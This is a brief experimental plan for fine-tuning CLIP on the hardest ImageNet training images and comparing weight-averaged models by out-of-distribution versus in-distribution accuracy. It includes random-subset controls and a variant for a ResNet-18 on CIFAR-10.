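1. Score the ImageNet training images by zero-shot CLIP's loss and check a sample of the hardest for wrong labels.
2. Fine-tune CLIP on all the images, on the hardest third and on a random third, with the same number of updates.
3. Average each fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one, for α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This gives 31 different models, including the zero-shot one, without further training.
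4. Plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each run, with a separate plot for each shifted test set.

Training only on hard examples is useful if its curve lies above the full-data curve at the same ID accuracy. If it lies above only the random-third curve, choosing examples by difficulty is better than choosing them at random, but not by enough to justify leaving out the other images.

Another test is to average the full-data model with the hard-third model. This would combine full training and hard examples after training, whereas the phase-out schedules were meant to combine them in sequence. Averaging two fine-tuned models can raise accuracy by itself, so the control would be an average of the full-data and random-third models.

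The same design would work for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 if the developer first trained a final layer on the frozen network, using all the images. Every run would start from the resulting model, which would also replace zero-shot CLIP in the averages.
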